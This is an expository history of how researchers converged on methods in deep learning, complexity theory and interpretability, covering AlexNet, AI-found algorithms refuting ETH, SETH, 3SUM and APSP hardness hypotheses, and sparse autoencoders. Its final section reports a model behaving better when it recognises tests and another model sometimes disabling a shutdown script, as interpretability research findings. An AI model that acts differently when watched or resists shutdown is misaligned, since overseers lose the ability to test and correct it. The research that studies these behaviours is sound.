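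Useful multilayer networks need nonlinear hidden units, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single layer. The perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold is nonlinear, but it does not work with gradient-based training, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which makes the gradient zero.

Networks trained in this way could compute the functions that Minsky and Papert had proved impossible for a single layer. Their hidden units also learned to represent simple features of the data that nobody had programmed. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

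That theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. Backpropagation can settle on a poor solution, so researchers had to adjust their networks by trial and error and often restart training. It was also slow on ordinary processors, and custom chips cost too much. Support vector machines were easier to train and came with mathematical guarantees. By the early 2000s most researchers had again lost interest in neural networks, although this time they had a working training rule.

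### AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet gave researchers far more labeled pictures than they had ever had. Its creators paid online workers to label the images, and the ImageNet contest used about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test picture and was wrong if none matched the label. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

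Koch and Peterson call the design nearly identical to LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. Both are convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. A network that learns to detect a feature in one part of the image can therefore detect it in any other part, which removes much of the difficulty that Rosenblatt's perceptron had with squares on the left and right.

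AlexNet was built on a new scale, with eight layers and 60 million adjustable values, compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and about 10,000 values. Krizhevsky trained it on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that can do thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. This suits neural networks because each layer computes many weighted sums that do not depend on one another. Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford had shown a few years earlier that these chips greatly speed up training. AlexNet also used a few newer techniques, including one that switches off units at random during training to keep the network from simply memorizing its examples.

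The neural network win at ImageNet in 2012 was prominent, its margin was too large to explain as luck or careful tuning, and it reached people who had no stake in neural networks. The field might have turned to neural networks within a few years anyway, because they had already won smaller contests, for example in handwriting recognition. Funding does not explain the shift well, because most of it came after the win. Google had started its Brain laboratory in 2011, but Facebook hired LeCun to set up a laboratory in 2013 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Planck's remark about generations does not fit well either, because Hinton and LeCun had been working on neural networks since the 1980s.

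### The case that AI became a monoculture

Koch and Peterson examined 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues to see how far the field had converged. They searched titles, abstracts and topics for keywords belonging to five approaches and estimated how fast papers on each were appearing. Work on deep learning surged from 2013, while work on the other approaches stagnated.

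They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and gets large harvests but loses diversity. They think benchmarks encouraged it. If publication depends on getting the best score, the safest plan for a young researcher is to make a small improvement to the current best method. Large companies had similar reasons to be cautious. An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, more than three times what the US government spent.

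Koch and Peterson argue that the field gave up everything other than accuracy that scientists used to value, such as simple models, efficient use of data and an understanding of why a method works. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht made the same complaint in 2017, when they accepted an award at a leading conference and compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied angrily that avoiding a working method because nobody can yet explain it is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight when you dropped them somewhere else. He did not deny that theory lagged behind practice.

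LeCun's reply explains much of the shift. Researchers would have been foolish to ignore a method that kept improving as they added data and computing power, when its rivals improved less. The word "monoculture" also overstates what the publication counts show, because the number of papers on other methods held roughly steady as the field grew very fast. Many of the new deep learning papers probably came from newcomers who had never worked on anything else. A keyword search also treats deep learning as one thing, although it includes designs that differ considerably, such as convolutional networks for images and the transformer, a 2017 design that relates every word in a passage to every other.

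Still, the reply leaves open what the neglected methods would have achieved with comparable effort, since nobody spent billions of dollars on Bayesian models. François Chollet, then at Google, told Koch and Peterson that training runs costing a hundred times as much had produced models perhaps twice as good, and that researchers would eventually have to explore something new. Returns per dollar may well have fallen, but extra spending continued to produce abilities that earlier models lacked, so few researchers have had to explore alternatives yet.

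### Merit or hardware

If AlexNet was mostly a larger version of a 1989 network, neural networks may have spent two decades out of favor because they lacked suitable chips. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 215*, attributes the Toronto team's success to graphics processors and discusses "The Hardware Lottery", an essay by Sara Hooker, then at Google. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's evidence includes a 2012 Google project that needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

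On a small scale, the same thing happened at BBN, where the equipment that symbolic researchers preferred held back a rival method. Schwartz and colleagues wrote their first speech programs on a computer built for LISP, the language of symbolic AI, and some experiments would have taken longer than the machine usually ran before breaking down. After rewriting the programs in another language for ordinary workstations, they could run them about ten times as fast, test more variations and improve accuracy markedly.

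Hardware does not explain the defeat of neural networks in the 1960s, when nobody had a good way to train several layers. It explains much more of their second decline, but AlexNet's success doesn't show how much, because AlexNet combined new chips with a far larger dataset and a far larger network. A graphics processor would have been of limited use in 1995 without millions of labeled pictures to train on. Cardon and colleagues also credit the revival to both massive data and computing power.

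Chance played a part, since nobody designed video game chips for neural networks. But supporters of other methods could buy the same chips and, according to Koch and Peterson, could not make as much use of them. When computing power gets cheaper every year, a method's ability to benefit from more of it is a real merit, though this was hard to see in 1995, when the methods scored about the same.

The lottery has become less random since then, because chip companies now design for deep learning. A new chip can cost $30 to $80 million and take two or three years to develop, so companies build for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision that Hinton helped invent, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips made for standard networks. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes an unconventional idea on today's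 hardware as "at best a high-risk long shot". The field's current agreement is therefore weaker evidence for deep learning than it looks, because a better method that needed different chips might well score badly at first.

### What remains of the symbolic critique

As of late 2026, all the leading general-purpose AI systems are built on deep networks. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems open for decades. Programs can reason and use language well without anyone writing the rules, contrary to what some critics believed. Symbolic methods survive as tools. For instance, mathematicians often check a network's proofs with Lean, a program that applies explicit logical rules to every step.

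Other criticisms of neural networks still stand. Nobody can read billions of weights as they can read a symbolic program's rules, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what large networks compute. A network that has answered a thousand questions correctly may fail on the next for no obvious reason, whereas a symbolic rule covers every case of the right form. Networks also learn inefficiently. A language model, for example, trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

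Newell and Simon's hypothesis that general intelligence requires a system that manipulates symbols is harder to judge. A neural network runs on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols, so its success is trivially consistent with the hypothesis. Whether large networks develop anything equivalent to Newell and Simon's symbolic expressions during training depends on what their internal activity represents.

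## Unproved hardness assumptions in complexity theory, 1999 to 2026

Complexity theorists study how much time computers need to solve problems. AI researchers could settle many arguments with a test score, but only a proof can show that a problem has no fast solution method, and for most problems complexity theorists do not know how to prove this. From 1999, many of them relied instead on a few unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. In October 2026, AI systems refuted four of the main assumptions in about three weeks.

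### 3-SAT and the exponential time hypotheses

Two of the assumptions grew out of 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. A small example is

(*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*).

Each bracket is a clause, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If *x* and *z* are true and *y* is false, the second clause fails. If only *x* is true, all three clauses hold, so the answer is yes. Three variables have eight combinations to try. Each extra variable doubles that number, and 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

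In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, his blog with Bill Gasarch, defines. Under ETH, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for *n* variables. This is a stronger claim than the conjecture P ≠ NP, which would still be true if 3-SAT took only 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps. By the 2010s the best algorithms for 3-SAT took roughly 1.31<sup>*n*</sup> steps, which is far better than 2<sup>*n*</sup> but still exponential.

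In *k*-SAT each clause has *k* parts, and the known shortcuts save less as *k* grows. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε above 0, there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in 2<sup>(1−ε)*n*</sup> steps, so the possible savings shrink toward zero. SETH implies ETH.

### How edit distance came to count as hard

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It is 1 for "cat" and "coat". The textbook algorithm fills in a table with a cell for every pair of positions, so it takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for strings of length *n*. For decades nobody could get this down to, say, *n*<sup>1.9</sup>. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk offered a reason in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (Unless SETH Is False)*.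 Their argument is a reduction, which turns one problem into another:

1. Split the variables of a formula into two halves. Each half has 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> combinations of values.
2. For each combination, write a list with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the combination already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.
3. The formula has a solution exactly when some list from the first half and some list from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Looking for such a pair is called the orthogonal vectors problem.
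4. Encode the lists from each half as one long string, in such a way that the edit distance between the two strings shows whether a pair exists.
5. Ignoring small factors, each string has 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> letters. An algorithm that took (length)<sup>1.9</sup> steps would therefore solve the original formula in about 2<sup>0.95*n*</sup> steps, however long its clauses, and SETH would be false.

Ryan Williams had worked out the first three steps in 2005. The hardness result is conditional, so it leaves open whether edit distance is hard, but a much faster algorithm for it would also refute SETH.

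In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi criticized press reports that treated a faster algorithm for edit distance as impossible, when it had been ruled out only if SETH holds. Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists have to assume something because they lack the tools to prove such limits. Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

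### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

The other two assumptions start from problems that ordinary algorithms solve fairly quickly:

- 3SUM asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to 0. The textbook algorithm takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and under the 3SUM hypothesis none takes *n*<sup>2−ε</sup> for any fixed ε above 0.
- All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the length of the shortest route between every two of *n* points in a network. The textbook algorithms take about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and under the APSP hypothesis none takes *n*<sup>3−ε</sup>.

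Researchers in fine-grained complexity came to sort problems by which hardness assumption a faster algorithm would disprove. In his lecture slides *Fine-Grained Complexity*, Bringmann groups problems on a map into SETH-hard, 3SUM-hard and APSP-hard regions. Some reductions run in both directions. Vassilevska Williams and Williams proved in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that APSP and several other problems either all have algorithms substantially faster than *n*<sup>3</sup> or none do.

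The reductions are a more plausible trigger for the field than the hypotheses, which came too early. Researchers in geometry had used 3SUM in this way since 1995, and ETH dates from 1999, but most of the reductions came after 2010. The reductions gave theorists a common explanation for why their algorithms had not improved in decades, a question that had bothered many of them separately.

### How good the evidence was

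Around 2024 Gasarch wrote a note on the reasons for believing the assumptions, and published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which Gasarch admitted was not mathematical evidence. In *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024), Beame made a similar case for the exponential time hypotheses, pointing out that over 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force.

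Gasarch had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP: a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, a huge and varied class, which seems too good to be true. This argument did not carry over to 3SUM or APSP, each of which had only 15 to 20 known equivalents by his count.

Equivalent problems make failed attempts more informative, because a failure to solve one is a failure to solve them all. But the failures are less informative if everyone tries the same few techniques. The conditional hardness results probably also discouraged further attempts, since a student who learned that a problem was 3SUM-hard had a good reason to work on something else. The lack of progress after that was partly a result of the belief in hardness, so it could not be strong evidence for that belief.

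Some results cast doubt on the assumption that 3SUM requires about *n*<sup>2</sup> time. In 2014 Allan Grønlund and Seth Pettie showed that about *n*<sup>1.5</sup> comparisons between numbers are enough to solve it, if the time spent deciding which comparisons to make is ignored. This suggested that *n*<sup>2</sup> was not a natural barrier, although it did not provide a practical algorithm. Lipton (2014), in *The 3SUM Assumption Is Wrong*, took it as evidence that "there should be an actual algorithm". Later work cut the number of comparisons to little more than *n*.

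Williams, whose own reduction underlies many of the SETH results, thought SETH was probably false. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), he gave it a 25 percent chance of being true, compared with 70 percent for ETH and 80 percent for P ≠ NP.

### The refutations of October 2026

On October 5, 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented algorithms that solve 3SUM in *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps and APSP in *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> (*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it produced the algorithm instead, without further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm, and Anthropic verified the main results in Lean.

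The algorithm solves a problem about triangles in networks, which many researchers considered one of the most reliably hard in the field. Earlier reductions had turned both 3SUM and APSP into this problem. One version of it amounts to multiplying an *N* × *D* matrix by a *D* × *N* matrix, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*<sup>2</sup> entries, but only *N*<sup>2</sup>/√*D* of them, scattered across the matrix, are needed. Calculating those one at a time takes about *N*<sup>2</sup>√*D* steps, and calculating the whole product takes slightly more than *N*<sup>2</sup>. Claude started from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones, and skipped every branch that no needed entry depends on. When *D* is small enough, this takes about *N*<sup>2</sup>/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps. Through the earlier reductions, this also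 speeds up 3SUM and APSP.

For a billion numbers, the improvement from *n*<sup>2</sup> to *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> is less than 2 percent, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams warn that the hidden constants are enormous. The improvement still refuted the hypotheses, because they ruled out any fixed saving in the exponent.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams thought SETH might need other techniques, partly because nobody knew a shortcut for it like the one Grønlund and Pettie had found for 3SUM. It lasted another three weeks. On October 26 OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm for *k*-SAT whose running time, Computational Complexity reports, is a polynomial factor times

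2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>.

The O hides a constant factor, but log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks toward 0 as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any constant *c* > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on October 16, again with no human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean.

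The fraction falls slowly and, with logarithms to base 2, is still 0.97 for a million variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the SAT solvers people use in practice.

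### What was lost and what survives

The reductions are proved theorems and remain true. What a problem gained or lost depends on the direction of the reduction.

| Problem | Link to a refuted assumption | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-shortest route between two points | Equivalent to APSP | Has a faster algorithm |
| Whether three of *n* points lie on a line | At least as hard as 3SUM | No faster algorithm, but 3SUM no longer gives a reason to think there is none |
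| Edit distance | A much faster algorithm would refute SETH | No faster algorithm, but SETH no longer gives a reason to think there is none |

Conditional hardness results of the second and third kinds lost their support, though their conclusions may still be true. The edit distance result lost only part of its support. Backurs and Indyk's encoding starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, for which nobody has found a substantially faster algorithm, so a theorist can assume that orthogonal vectors is hard and keep the rest of the argument. Other famous problems were unaffected. According to Computational Complexity, the new SAT algorithm does not help with the traveling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

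Theorists are already proposing weaker assumptions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest one about the version of the triangle problem that their algorithm does not speed up. In Computational Complexity, Gasarch suggests that 3SUM might need *n*<sup>1.5</sup> steps, but allows that an AI might later improve on that slightly. Gasarch also points out that one favorite assumption, the unique games conjecture, survived. It implies that even approximate answers to many problems are hard to find. OpenAI published its AI's proof of the conjecture in early October, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

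### Whether converging was a mistake

Agreeing to work with reductions was reasonable, because they allowed Claude's algorithm to speed up dozens of problems at once, when it would otherwise have been a modest improvement to a specialized matrix calculation. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this "a great success for fine-grained complexity" and add that the hypotheses were made to be tested. They helped build the field and have an interest in that reading, but the many new algorithms in their paper support it.

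Belief in the assumptions is harder to defend. The algebraic identity that Claude used dates from 1981 and Coppersmith's method from 1982, and the reduction from 3SUM was available by 2016. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same general approach with other identities and given up. After the refutation, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models the notes from one such attempt, along with Coppersmith's paper. Both found a fast algorithm for the triangle problem in about an hour. Without the notes, neither completed even the first step in three tries. So the decades of failure were due at least as much to how few people had pursued one promising idea, and how few variants they had tried, as to the difficulty of the problem.

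People also found other algorithms once they knew that one existed. Six weeks after the first paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) gave a different way to beat *n*<sup>2</sup>. It also extended the method to finding five numbers, or any larger odd number of them, that add up to a target. Gasarch now half-jokes, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), that a record might start to look unbeatable after 23 or 35 days because AI systems search so fast.

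Given the evidence, theorists who treated the four assumptions as nearly certain had converged prematurely. This did little direct harm, since nobody went without an algorithm they could have used. The harm may be greater for problems like edit distance, where a useful improvement might exist and the conditional result gave people a reason not to look for it. Williams avoided the error by building on SETH while estimating a 25% chance that it was true.

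## Sparse autoencoders in interpretability research, 2022 to 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of alignment research that aims to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations, converged on a method and then partly gave it up. From 2023, many of them worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few components that are easier to interpret. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team tried sparse autoencoders on a practical safety task, found that a much simpler tool did better, and cut back its research on them. Interpretability researchers now disagree about whether to keep trying to understand whole networks.

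### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation, and the obvious way to learn what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most. This works for some neurons, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

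The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat. Under this hypothesis, the network represents a feature by a pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three features:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
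|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row, adds the two results and sets a negative total to zero. If the picture shows only a cat, the total is 1 for the cat and −0.5 for the car and the boat, which the layer sets to zero. The check works equally well for a car or a boat alone, so two neurons can store three features, although the first neuron responds to all of them. If the picture shows a cat and a car together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the total for each of those two features is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together, which is true of most things a text might mention.

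In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that very small networks can store features in superposition. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, calls it a landmark that started the search for a practical solution. The paper left open how many polysemantic neurons in large networks are due to superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

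A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the mixed activity. Researchers train one as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, *x*, for each word or part of a word.
2. Compute the activation of each "latent", the autoencoder's own unit, as *f<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *w<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*). There are usually many more latents than neurons.
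3. Rebuild the original activity by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation: *x̂* = *c* + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>*.
4. Adjust *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* to reduce the loss, and repeat.

The usual loss in early work was

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*.

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the activation of each latent, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from few active latents. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would have one latent for each of the three rows. Training doesn't specify what each latent should represent, so a person or another language model names each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

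The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that the autoencoder underestimates how strongly features are present. If one feature is present at strength 1 and its latent has the right direction and activation *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design to address such biases and got better reconstructions at the same sparsity. Their work and the variants other teams produced were puzzle-solving of the kind Kuhn described.

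### What brought researchers to the method

In 2023 two groups, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reported latents in language models that each seemed to have a single meaning. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) presented resolving superposition as the foundation for the rest of the company's interpretability work. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. According to Robert Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025.

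The readable features probably triggered the shift. Olah had drawn attention to the difficulty of polysemantic neurons in 2018, and according to Sharkey the field made little concrete progress on it for several years. Sparse autoencoders partly solved a problem the field already considered acute, which is Kuhn's condition for a new paradigm. DeepMind also released a large set of trained autoencoders, which must have helped spread the method, but its team had adopted the method before then. One longtime critic, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, instead blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Prestige may have helped, but it does not explain why the shift came in 2023 and not earlier.

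Evidence that the features were useful for safety came later and was thin. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists some early successes, such as removing bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study looked at a single example, and some compared the method with simpler ones more carefully than others. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that most papers instead reported how well an autoencoder reconstructed the model's original activity.

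Researchers could use that score to tell which autoencoder was better by the field's own standard, but not what a given improvement was good for. Nobody wanted a reconstruction of a model's activations for its own sake, unlike the transcripts in DARPA's speech contests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, says that in the first six months after the 2023 results, the team learned little about whether the method would work.

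### Problems with the features

Latents often failed to match the features people expected, and some of these failures result from the training loss. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "snake" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the word is "snake". Using two separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activity at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "snake" latent that includes the initial letter, while the "begins with S" latent doesn't activate on that word. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone using the "begins with S" latent to find words beginning with S would unknowingly miss "snake".

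In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. If adding latents keeps producing finer divisions, it is unclear which size shows the model's own concepts. But small autoencoders miss features, and DeepMind found that larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. Even very large autoencoders lose a lot of information. When researchers replaced the activity of one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model did only as well as it would have with about 10 percent of its training compute.

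Researchers also had no agreed definition of a feature, and Sharkey traces many of the other confusions to this. Geneticists had worked without defining what genes were made of, but laboratories that repeated Sturtevant's crosses could get roughly the same map. Autoencoders give less consistent results. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which attempts to define a feature, cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

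Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check the latents against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The conference version reports that three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activity, but the gap shows that a good reconstruction score is poor evidence of having found the right features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the field's standard set of benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

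### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting prompts in which the user wants help doing harm, and used activations from the twentieth layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer, using learned weights. The competing sparse probes could use only one to about fifty latents. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts but thought the sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

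The experiment used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 similar examples for validation and 3,850 of a different kind. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and kept two jailbreaks out of the training data. They also made harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking how many words a harmful request contains.

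The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes using a single latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but fell further behind on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped they would outperform it. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

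The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. Compared with probes trained on the original activity, these scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones with the standard autoencoder. Evidently, some of the information needed to recognize harmful intent was missing from the reconstruction.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the sparse probes did not measure the quality of the autoencoder, since even a perfect one might not help if harmful intent does not depend on just a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. But the objection does not apply to the reconstruction result, because the probes in that test could use everything the autoencoder had preserved. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had decided to cut back because of several failures, including in attempts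 to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and that convincing uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

Sparse autoencoders also produced some favorable results. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, and realized that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this improved the data for every method, including the linear probe that performed best. An Anthropic team found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse. Other researchers found latents that represent whether a language model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing those latents could make the model invent an answer or decline to give one.

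The advantages were often smaller than they first seemed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve the results. Simple alternatives could also find faults in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win, but that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

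Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were still useful for exploration but that the field had probably invested too much in them. This conclusion is reasonable. One task could not show that the method was useless, but hundreds of researchers had entered the field with little evidence that its most popular method beat a linear probe at anything important, even though they could have run such comparisons in 2023.

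### Did the field have a paradigm?

In June 2025 Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability, which others had called preparadigmatic, already had a paradigm inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. Neuroscientists already believed that groups of neurons represent things jointly and that representations can overlap. They had long identified what a neuron does by finding the stimulus that excites it most, and had cooled or burned parts of brains to see what stopped working. Interpretability researchers similarly switch off parts of a network. The two fields also value similar discoveries. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump.

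Sharkey distinguishes two "waves" within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons until polysemanticity stopped them. In the second, researchers studied superposition and sparse autoencoders. By 2025 the anomalies had accumulated, and Sharkey thought the DeepMind results had finally brought the second wave to a crisis.

Several people replied that the comparison proved less than it seemed to. One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* pointed out that almost every science removes a part to see what changes. Another complained that Sharkey's history left out most other research on explaining machine learning models, which had already discussed many of the same difficulties. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) had divided that wider field differently, into people who think only models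 designed to be explained can be explained and people who try to explain any model after it has been built. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what Sharkey would call a field with no satisfactory paradigm for the problems that matter.

Sharkey accepted that whether interpretability is preparadigmatic depends on where one draws the field's boundary, and that it could count as preparadigmatic if one sees it as part of machine learning. Adam Shai, another researcher, asked what anyone should do differently if Sharkey was right, and Sharkey was not sure that the classification had practical consequences.

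Sharkey seems right that the researchers shared more than the word "preparadigmatic" suggests. It is less certain that the field was in a "crisis". Kuhn thought scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to adopt, but the DeepMind team stepped back from sparse autoencoders without a rival theory of how networks represent things. The team treated them more like an instrument that had performed badly.

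### The pragmatic turn and its critics

DeepMind's December 2025 essay went beyond sparse autoencoders and proposed giving up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favor of "pragmatic" interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable proxy task on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. DeepMind acknowledged that such a direction might also contain something related to misalignment,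 in which case subtracting it would itself cause the bad behavior, but thought this unlikely here.

In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They didn't need to look inside the network, because the model's written reasoning was conflicted about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

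One supporter quoted Kuhn's condition about solving acute problems and saw the new approach as the way a field earns a paradigm. A critic replied that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have given one. DeepMind agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the original aim a few days later. It compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, and simpler methods to printing a few values and guessing. As evidence of progress, it reports that the best explanation of one simple behavior in 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while similar behaviors in newly trained models with very few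 connections could be explained with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these were small models built to be readable, and the essay admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. A skeptic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind anyway.

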